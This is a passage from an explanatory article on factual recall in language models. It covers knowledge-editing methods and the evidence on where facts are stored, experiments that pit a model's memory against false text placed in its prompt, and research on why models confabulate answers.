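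### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

Causal tracing had pointed Meng and colleagues to the middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. They then tried ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. It worked best at the same token, and its results on rephrased prompts peaked at layer 18, close to the centre of the tracing effect. They took this agreement as confirmation that the middle MLP layers store factual associations.

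An edit could also work without changing the weights that store the original fact. Suppose an MLP in layer 5 adds 2 units of Kingston to the vector at "Jamaica", and researchers edit layer 15. The search for v* can produce a vector with 4 units of Spanish Town, which outweighs Kingston in the running total. The model now answers "Spanish Town", but the weights in layer 5 still link Jamaica to Kingston.

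If edits replaced facts in the place where tracing had found them, an edit to a particular fact should work best at the layers with the strongest tracing effect for that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this with 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They traced each fact separately, and the effect for many of them peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. They then edited each fact at nine different layers and measured

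rewrite score = (P(new answer) after − P(new answer) before) / (1 − P(new answer) before)

The score is 1 if the edit makes the new answer certain and 0 if it makes no difference.

ROME's average edit success was 99 per cent at layer 6, its usual layer in GPT-J, and more than 96 per cent at every other tested layer except the last. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

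This would be a weak test by itself, because ROME succeeded so often that there was little variance left to explain. Much of the layer's effect probably came from failures at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and tried other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening a correct answer. One task, which matched causal tracing as closely as possible, trained the model to give the right answer when the subject's vectors contained noise. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain. Tracing explained at most a further 3.2 per cent.

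Hase and colleagues still think causal tracing shows where a model's internal states carry a fact, but they think editing shows where researchers can best intervene to change the answer. They suggest that many layers could store the same fact, and that an edit to one layer can override what the others have added. They admit that this would be surprising, because later layers depend on getting the right information from earlier ones, and rearranging the layers arbitrarily does great damage. Meng and colleagues similarly conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact, but the edits also worked well outside the middle layers.

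Tracing may still help identify the right token, since ROME works best on average at the last token of the subject. Hase and colleagues accept this, but note that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence.

The mismatch could also mean that tracing is a poor guide to storage, since a restored state can carry a fact that an earlier layer supplied. Even then, editing might be no better. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this by looking for the best possible edit at a given location. In one example, editing seemed to confirm a location, but the best edits at random locations could work as well as adjusting the whole model. They conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that its location encodes the behaviour. Their edits changed internal states instead of weights, but the objection seems to apply to ROME too,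 because ROME finds v* by searching for whatever vector produces the desired answer.

### What should follow from a new fact

If Jamaica's capital moved to Spanish Town, the answers to related questions would change too, such as which airport is nearest the capital. Researchers call these changes ripple effects. Edited models sometimes get them right. After an edit changed Liberty Island's location to Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings included Loch Lomond. The prompt named the island, so later layers could draw on the edited vector.

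A question like "What is the capital of the country where Bob Marley was born?" is harder because it doesn't contain the word "Jamaica". A model might work out the country internally, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it got from Dallas to Texas. But if it does so only after the edited layer, or if the result doesn't resemble the key for the word "Jamaica", the edit won't take effect.

Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, tested GPT-J on MQuAKE, a set of multi-step questions that depend on up to four new facts. They made 16 edits at a time, let the model generate 20 tokens and searched the text for the right answer. The unedited model scored 5.0 per cent, and the model edited with MEMIT scored 15.3. Putting the new facts in the prompt, without changing any weights, gave 19.8 per cent. They also measured the share of the right answer's tokens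 that the model ranked first. On that measure, the model edited with MEMIT scored 21.1 per cent, hardly more than the unedited model's 20.4, while the model with the facts in its prompt scored 34.5.

MEMIT tripled the score or barely changed it, depending on the scoring method. GPT-J also failed most of these questions when the prompt contained the new facts, so part of the problem is that this old model is poor at multi-step questions.

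Results on RippleEdits, a set of questions about the consequences of an edit, were even less clear. In generated text, the unedited GPT-J scored 54.3 per cent and MEMIT 47.5. The unedited model probably benefited from questions that check whether other facts stayed the same. When Pohl and colleagues counted top-ranked tokens instead, MEMIT scored 50.2 per cent and the unedited model 35.3. Searching generated text for an answer can also produce false successes. Asked where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, one model wrote about the Italian parliament, then added that he was born in Rome. The search found "Rome" and counted the answer as correct.

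An edited model may also go back to the old fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Xie and colleagues in which carefully written prompts caused this. The example with layers 5 and 15 suggests how it could happen. If a prompt changes the key so that layer 15 adds only 1 unit of Spanish Town, the 2 units of Kingston from layer 5 outweigh it, and the model answers Kingston again. Ordinary training can also leave both answers in place. The fine-tuned models that Davidson and colleagues tested still accepted an old answer after they had learned to produce a new one.

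### "Is not" and "true or false"

Liu and colleagues argue that edits often fail even without multi-step reasoning. They tested nine methods on two models, with 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. One edit changed the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They then had the model complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and a negated version ending in "is not". A model that had accepted the new fact should not complete the negated prompt with "English". They also asked the model whether "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" was true or false.

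The table shows MEMIT's results on two of the four datasets. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of prompts to which the model gave exactly the new answer. The last column gives the percentage of new statements that the model called true after the edits. That column excludes statements that the model called true both before and after the edits, and those for which it gave no true-or-false answer before the edits.

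| Model and dataset | Plain prompt | Negated prompt | Called true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MultiCounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 64.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, WikiCounterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiCounterFact | 93.4 | 72.2 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WikiCounterfact | 58.0 | 14.8 | 13.6 |

In another test, Liu and colleagues edited Llama 3 with the statement that Darrieux's language "is not English", and did the same for the other facts in MultiCounterFact. On the plain prompts, the model then gave the rejected answer, such as English for Darrieux, 81.5 per cent of the time. They conclude that an edit mostly links a name to an answer, largely regardless of the words between them. They compare this with adversarial attacks, in which a little meaningless noise makes an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon.

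The model's structure makes this result less surprising. The vector at "Darrieux" can't contain information about later words, so MEMIT uses the same key whether the sentence continues with "is" or "is not". The search for the new value makes "English" more likely after "is" but does nothing to make it less likely after "is not". But the same restriction applies to facts learned in training. If early layers add "French" at "Darrieux", they do so before the model reaches "not", so the model has to handle the negation at later positions.

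The negation test therefore needs a comparison with unedited models, which Liu and colleagues' results don't include. An unedited model can also favour the wrong answer after a negation, as Marks and Tegmark found with "The city of Paris is not in", so even an edit that replaced a fact perfectly could fail the test. To find out how much of the failure comes from editing, researchers would have to give the unedited model the same negated prompts and count how often it produces the old answer.

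The WikiCounterfact results also contradict the claim that all the methods collapse under negation on every dataset. In Liu and colleagues' own figures, negated prompts usually led to the new answer less often on this dataset than on the others, although they write the opposite. Llama 3 edited with MEMIT produced the new answer on only 6.2 per cent of negated prompts. That doesn't necessarily mean it understood the negation, because on 80.3 per cent of those prompts it still gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even though it usually produced something else.

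The true-or-false questions contain no negation, so trouble with "not" can't explain the low scores on them. After MEMIT edits on MultiCounterFact, Qwen2.5 gave the new answer to 93.4 per cent of plain prompts but called only 37.3 per cent of the new statements true. Davidson and colleagues found the opposite order in ordinary training, where models recognised new facts before they could produce them. The experiments used different models and facts, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that an edit may raise the score of "English" without giving the model everything it would normally learn with the fact. The gap varies a great deal. After AlphaEdit edits, Llama 3 called 76.5 per cent of the new MultiCounterFact statements true.

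### Controlling an answer and replacing a fact

A successful ROME edit shows that changing one MLP matrix is enough to link a subject to a new answer, and that the rest of the model can use that link in sentences that played no part in the edit. The formula also leaves most neighbouring facts unchanged, so the matrix behaves at least roughly like the linear memory the formula assumes. The matrix could behave this way even if training had stored the link between Jamaica and Kingston in another layer.

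To show that a fact was originally in a particular matrix, it helps to know where training could have put it. Garcia and colleagues knew this for their small model of books and authors because they had put the facts into the MLP themselves, but nobody knows this about GPT-J. ROME worked in nearly every layer that Hase and colleagues tried, so its success doesn't narrow down where a fact was stored, as an edit that worked in only one layer would.

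Showing that an edit has replaced the old fact requires more than getting the new answer to the edited prompt. If an edit changes Jamaica's capital from Kingston to Spanish Town, the model should also label "Kingston is the capital of Jamaica" false and answer "Spanish Town" when a question only implies the country. It should do both about as reliably as it does for capitals it learned in training. A company that only wants a chatbot to stop giving an outdated answer may not need to meet this standard, but anyone claiming that the fact itself has changed does.

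## Conflict experiments: the model's memory against the text in front of it

Conflict experiments give a model a prompt that contradicts a fact stored in its weights, such as "The capital of Jamaica is London. Q: What is the capital of Jamaica? A:". A model that recalls the capital from its weights answers "Kingston", and one that retrieves it from the prompt answers "London". If both sources gave the same city, the answer wouldn't show which one the model used. The same conflict arises when a company updates a chatbot by putting a new fact in its prompt, because the weights still hold the old one.

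"London" isn't necessarily a mistake, because nothing in the prompt indicates whether the first sentence is an error, a correction or the premise of a novel. These experiments measure which source a model follows, not whether it was the right one to follow, which depends on what the user wanted.

### Country, city and model size

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) paired each of 248 countries and territories with the capitals of the others to make 62,992 prompts. They tested GPT-2 and Pythia models, the largest with 2.8 billion weights. Pythia's training text is public, so they could count how often each name appeared in it.

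The more often a country appeared in the training data, the more often the models gave its real capital. This fits the associative-memory theory, in which training stores frequent facts more strongly. Models were also less likely to copy a false capital from the prompt when its name was common, such as Beijing, than when it was rare, such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. This may be because the weights already link Beijing firmly to China. As models grew larger, they relied more on memory, first for the most frequent countries and then for rarer ones.

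*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) measures how a subject's popularity affects whether a model follows the prompt when the prompt conflicts with the model's own answer. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of popularity lowered the odds of following the prompt by 31 to 40 per cent, so odds of 2 to 1 would fall to about 1.3 to 1.

### The same test on 31 models

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 on Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral models with up to 32 billion weights, and added five other relations. Larger models again gave the memorised answer more often. The rank correlation between model size and reliance on memory was 0.48 for capitals and about 0.8 for athletes' sports, book authors, company headquarters and company founders. The trend is partly due to how many facts the models store, since some smaller models couldn't recall any book authors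 and so had no memorised answer to give.

The frequency effect held in 17 of the 31 models and disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may firmly store the capitals of even rarely mentioned countries, or that the study's frequency estimates, which came from a general word list, don't match Qwen's training data. A simpler explanation may be that these two models gave the memorised capital too rarely for frequency to have much effect. In the comparison of question wordings, they gave it in only 0 and 2.1 per cent of cases with the standard question.

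Further training after the main phase had no consistent effect on how much the models relied on memory. For capitals, it raised reliance by 41 percentage points in the Ministral models trained to follow instructions, but lowered it by 14 points in those trained to reason and by 10 points in Qwen3.

The wording of the question often mattered more than any of this. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital after the standard question, but gave it 71 per cent of the time when the prompt ended "The capital of Jamaica is" (with the country varying), and 95 per cent when it ended "Of course, the capital of Jamaica is". The paper's abstract gives the largest effect of phrasing as 80 percentage points, but the results in its main text reach 95. So a test that uses only one wording can't show whether a model generally relies more on its memory or its prompt.

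The text around the false statement also changed the result:

- A second copy of the false sentence raised the share of copied answers to between 85 and 97 per cent in every Pythia model.
- About 128 tokens on plant cells, placed between the false sentence and the question, raised it from 29 to 93 per cent in Pythia-2.8B. The same filler lowered it by 39 points in one Ministral model.
- Changing "is London" to "is not London" hardly affected the smallest Pythia model tested, but made the largest one 42 points less likely to prefer the false city.

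All 31 models received plain text without the usual chat formatting, and the main scoring method used only the first ten tokens they generated. The results are therefore little evidence of how a reasoning model behaves when it can compare the two answers before responding.

### Memory heads and context heads

Since each component adds its output to the residual stream, "Kingston" and "London" can both gain points in the same forward pass. Yu and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible. They took the dot product of each head's output with the output table's row for the real capital, and subtracted the same product for the false one:

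head's preference = score added to "Kingston" − score added to "London"

Heads with a consistently positive result are memory heads, and those with a negative one are in-context heads. In Pythia-1.4B, which has 384 heads, the researchers picked the most effective memory head and multiplied the vectors it passes on by −0.7. The model then copied the false city in 86.2 per cent of cases (88 according to the abstract), up from 26, and gave the real capital in 4 per cent, down from 43.

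Multiplying by −0.7 reverses the head's effect as well as weakening it. Suppose Kingston leads London by 4 points and the head supplies 3 of them. Switching the head off would leave Kingston ahead by 1. Multiplying by −0.7 turns the 3 points into −2.1, so London leads by 1.1. The experiment shows that one head can control the answer, but not that the head normally determines it.

Strengthening the same head raised the share of real capitals only from 43 to 50 per cent. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) also reports that copying is easier to induce than recall. One explanation Yu and colleagues offer is that recall also depends on the MLP layers, which changing an attention head leaves alone. The head was also specialised, mostly promoting geographical words. On CounterFact, which covers many kinds of fact, reversing it made the model copy less often and produce more answers that matched neither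 source.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, used attention knockout to trace recall and copying in GPT-2 XL when the prompt contained a false sentence such as "The capital of Jamaica is London." The last position first took in information about the question, then took in the competing capitals in later layers. When the model had answered from memory, blocking attention to the false capital made the real one more probable, while blocking attention to the country's name in the false sentence made the real one less probable. The false sentence therefore gives the model London to copy, but its mention of Jamaica also helps the model recall Kingston.

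Jin and colleagues then removed selected heads from eight models, using only questions that the models could answer from memory. Removing context heads raised the share of memorised answers from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent, and removing memory heads raised the share of copied answers from 50.3 to 88.8 per cent.

These results suggest two separate sets of heads, but Yu and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both selected heads using a single false sentence. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, also used longer passages that supported the false answer with invented evidence. They ranked the heads of a Gemma model by how much removing each one favoured the false capital. With a single false sentence, removing any one of the top four raised the false capital's probability by 11 to 18 percentage points. With the longer passages, removing one of these four lowered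 it by 13 points and removing another lowered it by 17, so these two heads favoured memory in one prompt and context in the other.

This is unsurprising, because a head's output depends on the vectors it receives. For the same reason, changes to several heads can work against each other. With the longer passages, the real capital had a probability of 0.03. The best single change raised it to 0.12 and a few together raised it to 0.24, but ten together raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues improved on this by running the model twice. They saved the chosen heads' outputs from an unmodified first run and added scaled copies during the second.

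*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) compared the most important attention heads for recall with those for tasks that rely on the prompt. The top 10 per cent of heads for each overlapped by 21 per cent in a small Qwen model and 16 per cent in a small Llama model. Two random selections of that size would overlap by about 10 per cent. Recall and retrieval from the prompt therefore use mostly different heads, though some serve both.

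### Retrieval heads

Studies of long prompts found a clearer separation. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked about it. The sentence contained something the model couldn't have learned in training, so a correct answer had to come from the prompt. A head counted as copying a token if it paid most attention to that token in the hidden sentence just as the model generated it. Each head then received a score:

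retrieval score = tokens of the hidden sentence that the head copied / tokens in the hidden sentence

Wu and colleagues called a head a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1. About 3 to 6 per cent of heads qualified in models from four families. When they switched off the top 50, every model's score on the hidden-sentence test fell below 50 per cent, while switching off 50 random heads had a much weaker effect. In one test, the hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco, but the model without its retrieval heads gave a fluent answer that recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead.

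Masking the retrieval heads barely changed scores on tests where the model answered directly from its weights. It lowered scores when the model wrote out its reasoning first, because the model then has to read back the question and its own earlier text. The list of Nepalese kings that helped Gemini name the tenth was earlier text that Gemini had to read back, so recalling a fact with the help of thinking probably also depends partly on retrieval heads.

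This definition only finds heads that copy word for word. If a prompt says that Yuki lives near the Eiffel Tower and asks who has been to Paris, a head can attend to "Eiffel Tower" but add "Yuki" to the running total, because the vector at "Eiffel Tower" already contains information about the earlier name. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) therefore scored heads by how much they raised the right answer's score when reading from the hidden sentence, compared with the rest of the prompt.

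Disabling the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B, by replacing the vectors that control where each head attends with an average, lowered the model's score for matching the right answer from 0.401 to 0 on questions that required understanding the hidden sentence. Disabling the 50 heads that ranked highest on word-for-word copying lowered it to 0.292. Performance stayed near its original level on questions such as which country Paris belongs to, on well-known facts about people, and on simple sums. This is the best evidence here that a model can lose retrieval and keep recall. Showing the reverse would require an intervention that removed recall and left retrieval intact.

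Even a carefully chosen list of heads only describes the model's average behaviour, because different heads copy at different steps. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that about 13 heads copied at a typical step in a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights, but 238 of its 1,024 heads copied at some point. The researchers let the model generate each token, disabled the heads that had just copied it, and had the model generate it again. As the number of disabled heads rose to 20, accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 0, even though other heads began copying in their place.

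Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, found a similar contrast without selecting heads. Attention heads set their attention shares by comparing vectors, and these vectors contain a few unusually large numbers. Replacing those numbers with an average cut accuracy at copying a password from the prompt from 100 per cent to between 0 and 9. Accuracy on facts about cities fell less, from about 99 per cent to between 76 and 88. But the replacement also cut accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive to between 2 and 11 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The models may have stopped giving usable answers to some kinds of question, so these results are weaker evidence about retrieval than those from masking heads.

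### Recall and retrieval in practice

Retrieval makes facts easier to update. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory methods, describes knowledge in a model's weights as often less transparent and harder to edit safely than knowledge stored outside the model. If Jamaica moved its capital, someone could correct one document, and every later prompt that included the document would contain the new name. In the tests by Pohl and colleagues, putting facts in the prompt also helped GPT-J with multi-step questions more than editing its weights did. But the update works only while the text is in the prompt, and even then the model may not follow it. The 95-point swing in Qwen3-14B came from changing the question while the statement in the prompt stayed the same.

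A retrieved answer is also easier to trace. A reader can open the document and check whether it names Kingston, whereas tracing a recalled answer to its training text requires heavy computation and often leads to passages that don't state the fact. But a citation doesn't prove that the model used the document, because the model may have recalled the same answer from its weights. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja et al., 2025) reports that the activity of retrieval heads reliably distinguishes answers taken from the prompt from recalled ones and can locate the words the model used. This method requires access to the model's internal states, which users of most commercial chatbots don't have.

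Search should help most with rare facts, since models often fail to recall them even when the weights hold them. Claude 4.5 Opus scored far higher on the FACTS questions that allowed a search tool than on those that didn't, although the two sets contain different questions. But models also tend to follow the prompt more readily when the subject is obscure, so a false page about a village is more likely to mislead them than one about Jamaica, and the weights are less likely to hold anything that contradicts it.

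A false web page would usually sway a model's answer more than a single false sentence. Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. The share of answers that followed the prompt rose in all 31 models, by 19 percentage points in the median model and by 57 in the most affected. In the Gemma model tested by Li and colleagues, the real capital had a probability of only 3 per cent after such a passage, although capitals are among the easiest facts to recall.

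A search usually returns several pages, and some of them may be right. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites two studies in which models given contradictory passages preferred the one that matched their memory. GPT-2 XL did so 97.6 per cent of the time when its prompt contained both the real capital and a false one. Attention knockout indicated that it copied the real capital from the prompt instead of recalling it, so its weights seem to have influenced which sentence it copied. This preference protects a model against one false page among several, but it would also favour an outdated page over a correct new one if the model had learned the old fact. If several sites copy the same error, the effect of repetition in the Pythia models suggests that a model could become more likely to give the false answer.

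In all these conflict tests, researchers chose the false text and put it in the prompt. A current model with a search tool can check who published a page, run a second search or point out that its sources disagree. The tests show that fluent false text can override a fact the model can recall, but they can't show how often a model that searches for itself would repeat a false claim to a user.

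## Invented answers: when and why recall turns into confabulation

A language model that can't recall a fact still produces a next token, because softmax always ranks some token first. As Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), any model that gives every text some probability will sometimes produce false ones. The model generates "I don't know" only if training has made that continuation more probable than a plausible name or date.

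A language model confabulates when it gives a fluent, specific but false answer, such as a wrong name or date, without intent to deceive. The word comes from research on patients with memory disorders. In most papers on language models, the term is "hallucination" instead.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

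Models also rarely declined to answer the WikiProfile questions. Fewer than 5 per cent of the responses that Calderon and Yona collected were partly correct, unattempted or impossible to check. Nearly all the rest were either right or wrong. But the prompts asked only for a short answer, which may have discouraged the models from declining.

### Missing facts, lost facts and stored falsehoods

When a model names the wrong capital for Jamaica, its weights may not hold the link to Kingston, or the model may have failed to recall it. In both cases, the model outputs whatever else scores highest, which amounts to a guess. The guess may still draw on related facts, such as the names of other Caribbean cities.

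A model can also answer wrongly because it correctly recalls something false, such as "Spanish Town" as the capital of Jamaica, learned from old books. Kalai and colleagues treat errors in the training text as a separate cause of wrong answers, and note that later training removes some of the copied errors, such as common misconceptions.

Repeating the question can help tell these cases apart. A model should keep repeating a stored falsehood, while its guesses often vary, as the three birthdays did. But a model can also make the same guess every time, and repetition doesn't show whether the right answer is missing or stored but out of reach. Calderon and Yona use encoding questions to separate those last two cases. They argue that fixing missing facts requires larger models or more training data, while fixing out-of-reach facts requires training that helps a model use what it has stored.

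### Model size and the popularity of a topic

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) measured how invented answers depend on a model's size and on how much people have written about a topic. The researchers asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. The prompt asked for the list without commentary, so the models had little opportunity to answer that they couldn't recall ten.

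The models produced 8,913 references. A service called SourceVerify compared their titles, authors, dates and other details with library catalogues and similar records. Matching details raised a reference's score and contradictions lowered it. Smith and colleagues multiplied this score by a rating of how relevant the reference was, which gave a quality between 0 and 1. They then fitted a formula to the results of 16 dense models, which use all their weights for every token:

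quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of weights (in billions, the unit that makes the coefficients work) and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The formula predicts these qualities:

| Model size | School dropout prevention in rural areas | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
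| 8 billion weights | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 70 billion weights | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| 405 billion weights | 0.35 | 0.81 |

Model size alone explains 42 per cent of the variance in the 16 models' results, and adding the topic raises this to 60 per cent. Training matters too, since models of the same size differed in quality by up to 0.23.

Smith and colleagues divide the curve into three regimes. In the lowest, models mostly fill in a template. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights produced nine references on political science, and eight were the same book with different publication years. Qwen3-8B used only 62 surnames for the first authors of 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics.

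On the ramp, quality rises steadily with the logarithms of model size and topic frequency. Models in this range often name a real paper but get some details wrong. SourceVerify fully confirmed 30 per cent of the references from the Llama model with 8 billion weights, 63 per cent from the one with 70 billion and 72 per cent from the one with 405 billion.

Once models reach the ceiling, making them larger should bring little improvement. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 scored between 0.76 and 0.81, but DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 0.847, so the ceiling may be higher than the first three suggest. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 0.43 on rural school dropout, compared with 0.90 on climate change. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion weights to reach 0.90 on rural school dropout, though their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far beyond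 the sizes they tested, and they recommend retrieval for such topics instead.

The curve fits the theory that stored facts interfere with each other, because frequent facts should produce a stronger signal and larger models should have less noise. But it doesn't prove the theory, and the S shape itself is uncertain. When the researchers varied how much credit partly relevant references received, the S-shaped curve explained 50 to 61 per cent of the variance and a straight line explained 48 to 57 per cent.

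A topic with more scholarly works probably exposes a model to its best-known papers more often, but it also gives the model more papers to remember. The models could choose which references to list, and they needed only ten for each topic, from 1.2 million works on climate change but just 32 on rural school dropout. This difference in choice could explain part of the difference between topics.

Citation counts are better evidence that repetition matters. The papers that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations for the version with 8 billion weights and 806 for the version with 405 billion, so the larger model could recall less-cited papers. This is only a correlation, but Allen-Zhu and Li also found in controlled experiments that models store more when each fact appears more often in training.

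Matthew Smith co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it. His four co-authors compared its results with human judgements. In the sample they checked, the service never accepted an invented reference, but it failed to confirm 17 real ones, each of which contained at least one mistake.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues argue that a model would invent some answers even if it had unlimited capacity and its training text contained no errors. Their argument concerns pretrained models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet been trained to be helpful or truthful. It builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many things appear in the sample only once, many others probably don't appear at all.

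Suppose the training text states people's birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. By Turing's estimate, another statement from the same kind of source would have a 20 per cent chance of being about someone whose birthday the training text never mentioned. A model that imitates the text well will state such people's birthdays equally often. It has to guess them, and each guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so nearly 20 per cent of the birthdays it states should be wrong.

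The proof gives a somewhat lower figure, which holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Here s is the share of facts seen once, m is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), and N is the number of statements. For the same s, the minimum error rate is 18.0 per cent minus δ with 100 million statements and 7.7 per cent minus δ with 1 million.

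The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It compares statements whose probability under the model is above a threshold, and equals the difference between how often they occur in the model's output and in the training distribution. Pretraining should keep δ small, because if the model produced these statements too often or too rarely, rescaling their probabilities would reduce its training penalty.

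The 20 million birthdays that appear only once serve only to estimate how many birthdays are missing from the training data. The minimum would still apply if a model memorised all 20 million, so it does not imply that models forget facts they have seen only once.

The theorem is a special case of a more general result about telling valid statements from invalid ones. Any language model can classify statements this way by accepting those whose probability exceeds a threshold. Kalai and colleagues consider a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. They prove that a well-calibrated model generates errors at a rate at least roughly twice its error rate on this test. Misspellings are rare because spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, which makes the test easy. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so the test is harder and errors are more likely.

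Country capitals don't either, but they appear so often in training text that s is close to 0 and the formula gives no useful minimum. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, that models rarely get capitals wrong. They also expect most publications to appear in several places, so the formula doesn't explain why models invent so many references. They suggest that neural networks represent this kind of fact poorly, which would fit the strong effect of model size that Smith and colleagues found.

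Simulations support the central prediction. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns found that the rate of invented statements rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6 per cent of the training examples made the model less well calibrated and in some cases halved its rate of invented statements.

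The result doesn't show that every language model must invent answers. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never would. It looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It avoids errors by being badly calibrated in their sense, and further training can move a language model in the same direction.

The result also assumes that facts follow no pattern. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) focus on the 2023 version, which treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. Under that assumption, a model could almost never make a correct discovery. They add a group of unseen statements that the training data makes plausible. If a share γ of the model's guesses within this group is true, the model should produce γ / (1 − γ) true statements for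 each false one. That is one true statement for every false one when γ is 50 per cent, and one for every nine false ones when γ is 10 per cent.

Researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences. Training sets with more facts that appeared only once led to more correct answers that the models couldn't have seen before. So the tendency to go beyond the training data, which produces false birthdays, can be useful where there are patterns to learn. Ordinary facts sometimes have such patterns too. For example, an Ethiopian first name makes Addis Ababa a reasonable guess for where someone died.

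Missing facts may account for only a minority of errors on well-documented subjects. Most of GPT-5's failures on WikiProfile involved facts it had stored but couldn't recall, and the statistical argument doesn't cover those failures.

### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

To decline a question for the right reason, a model needs some internal sign that it lacks the answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found one for names. They asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to split the vector at the name's last token into features, and gave each feature a score:

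separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

Some features responded almost only to known names and others almost only to unknown ones, across all four categories. The features that best separated the two were in the middle layers. One known-name feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and its unknown-name counterpart responded to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

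The researchers then tested whether these features affected refusals in the chat version of the model. They asked 100 questions about unknown names in each category. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller model decline almost every time. Removing that feature's direction from the weights made the model decline much less often. The model normally declined to answer a question about an invented player called Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when the researchers strengthened the known-name feature.

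The unknown-name feature also made later heads attend less to the name. Those heads normally carry facts about it to the end of the prompt, so the feature may interfere with recall as well as encourage a refusal. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-weight model and in a Llama model. The researchers also had to add a vector about twice as long as the model's own, so the experiment shows that the feature can control refusals but is weaker evidence of how much it normally does.

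They found the features in the base model, before its training as a chatbot. This suggests that the later training taught the model to use a signal it already had.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced the answer about Dallas, describes a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to a "can't answer" response are active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name activates other features that suppress them, and the model answers. When the researchers activated the features for familiar names themselves, the model answered that Michael Batkin, an unknown person, played chess.

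The circuit can also misfire without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. His name was probably familiar enough to suppress the refusal, but the model couldn't recall any of his papers.

Both mechanisms respond to how familiar the name is, which is only a rough guide to whether the model can recall a particular fact. "Jamaica" should count as familiar in any question, including one about who ran its postal service in 1911. If a model relied on this signal alone, obscure questions about famous subjects would be especially likely to produce invented answers. Neither study measured how many of a model's errors arise this way.

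### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't hold

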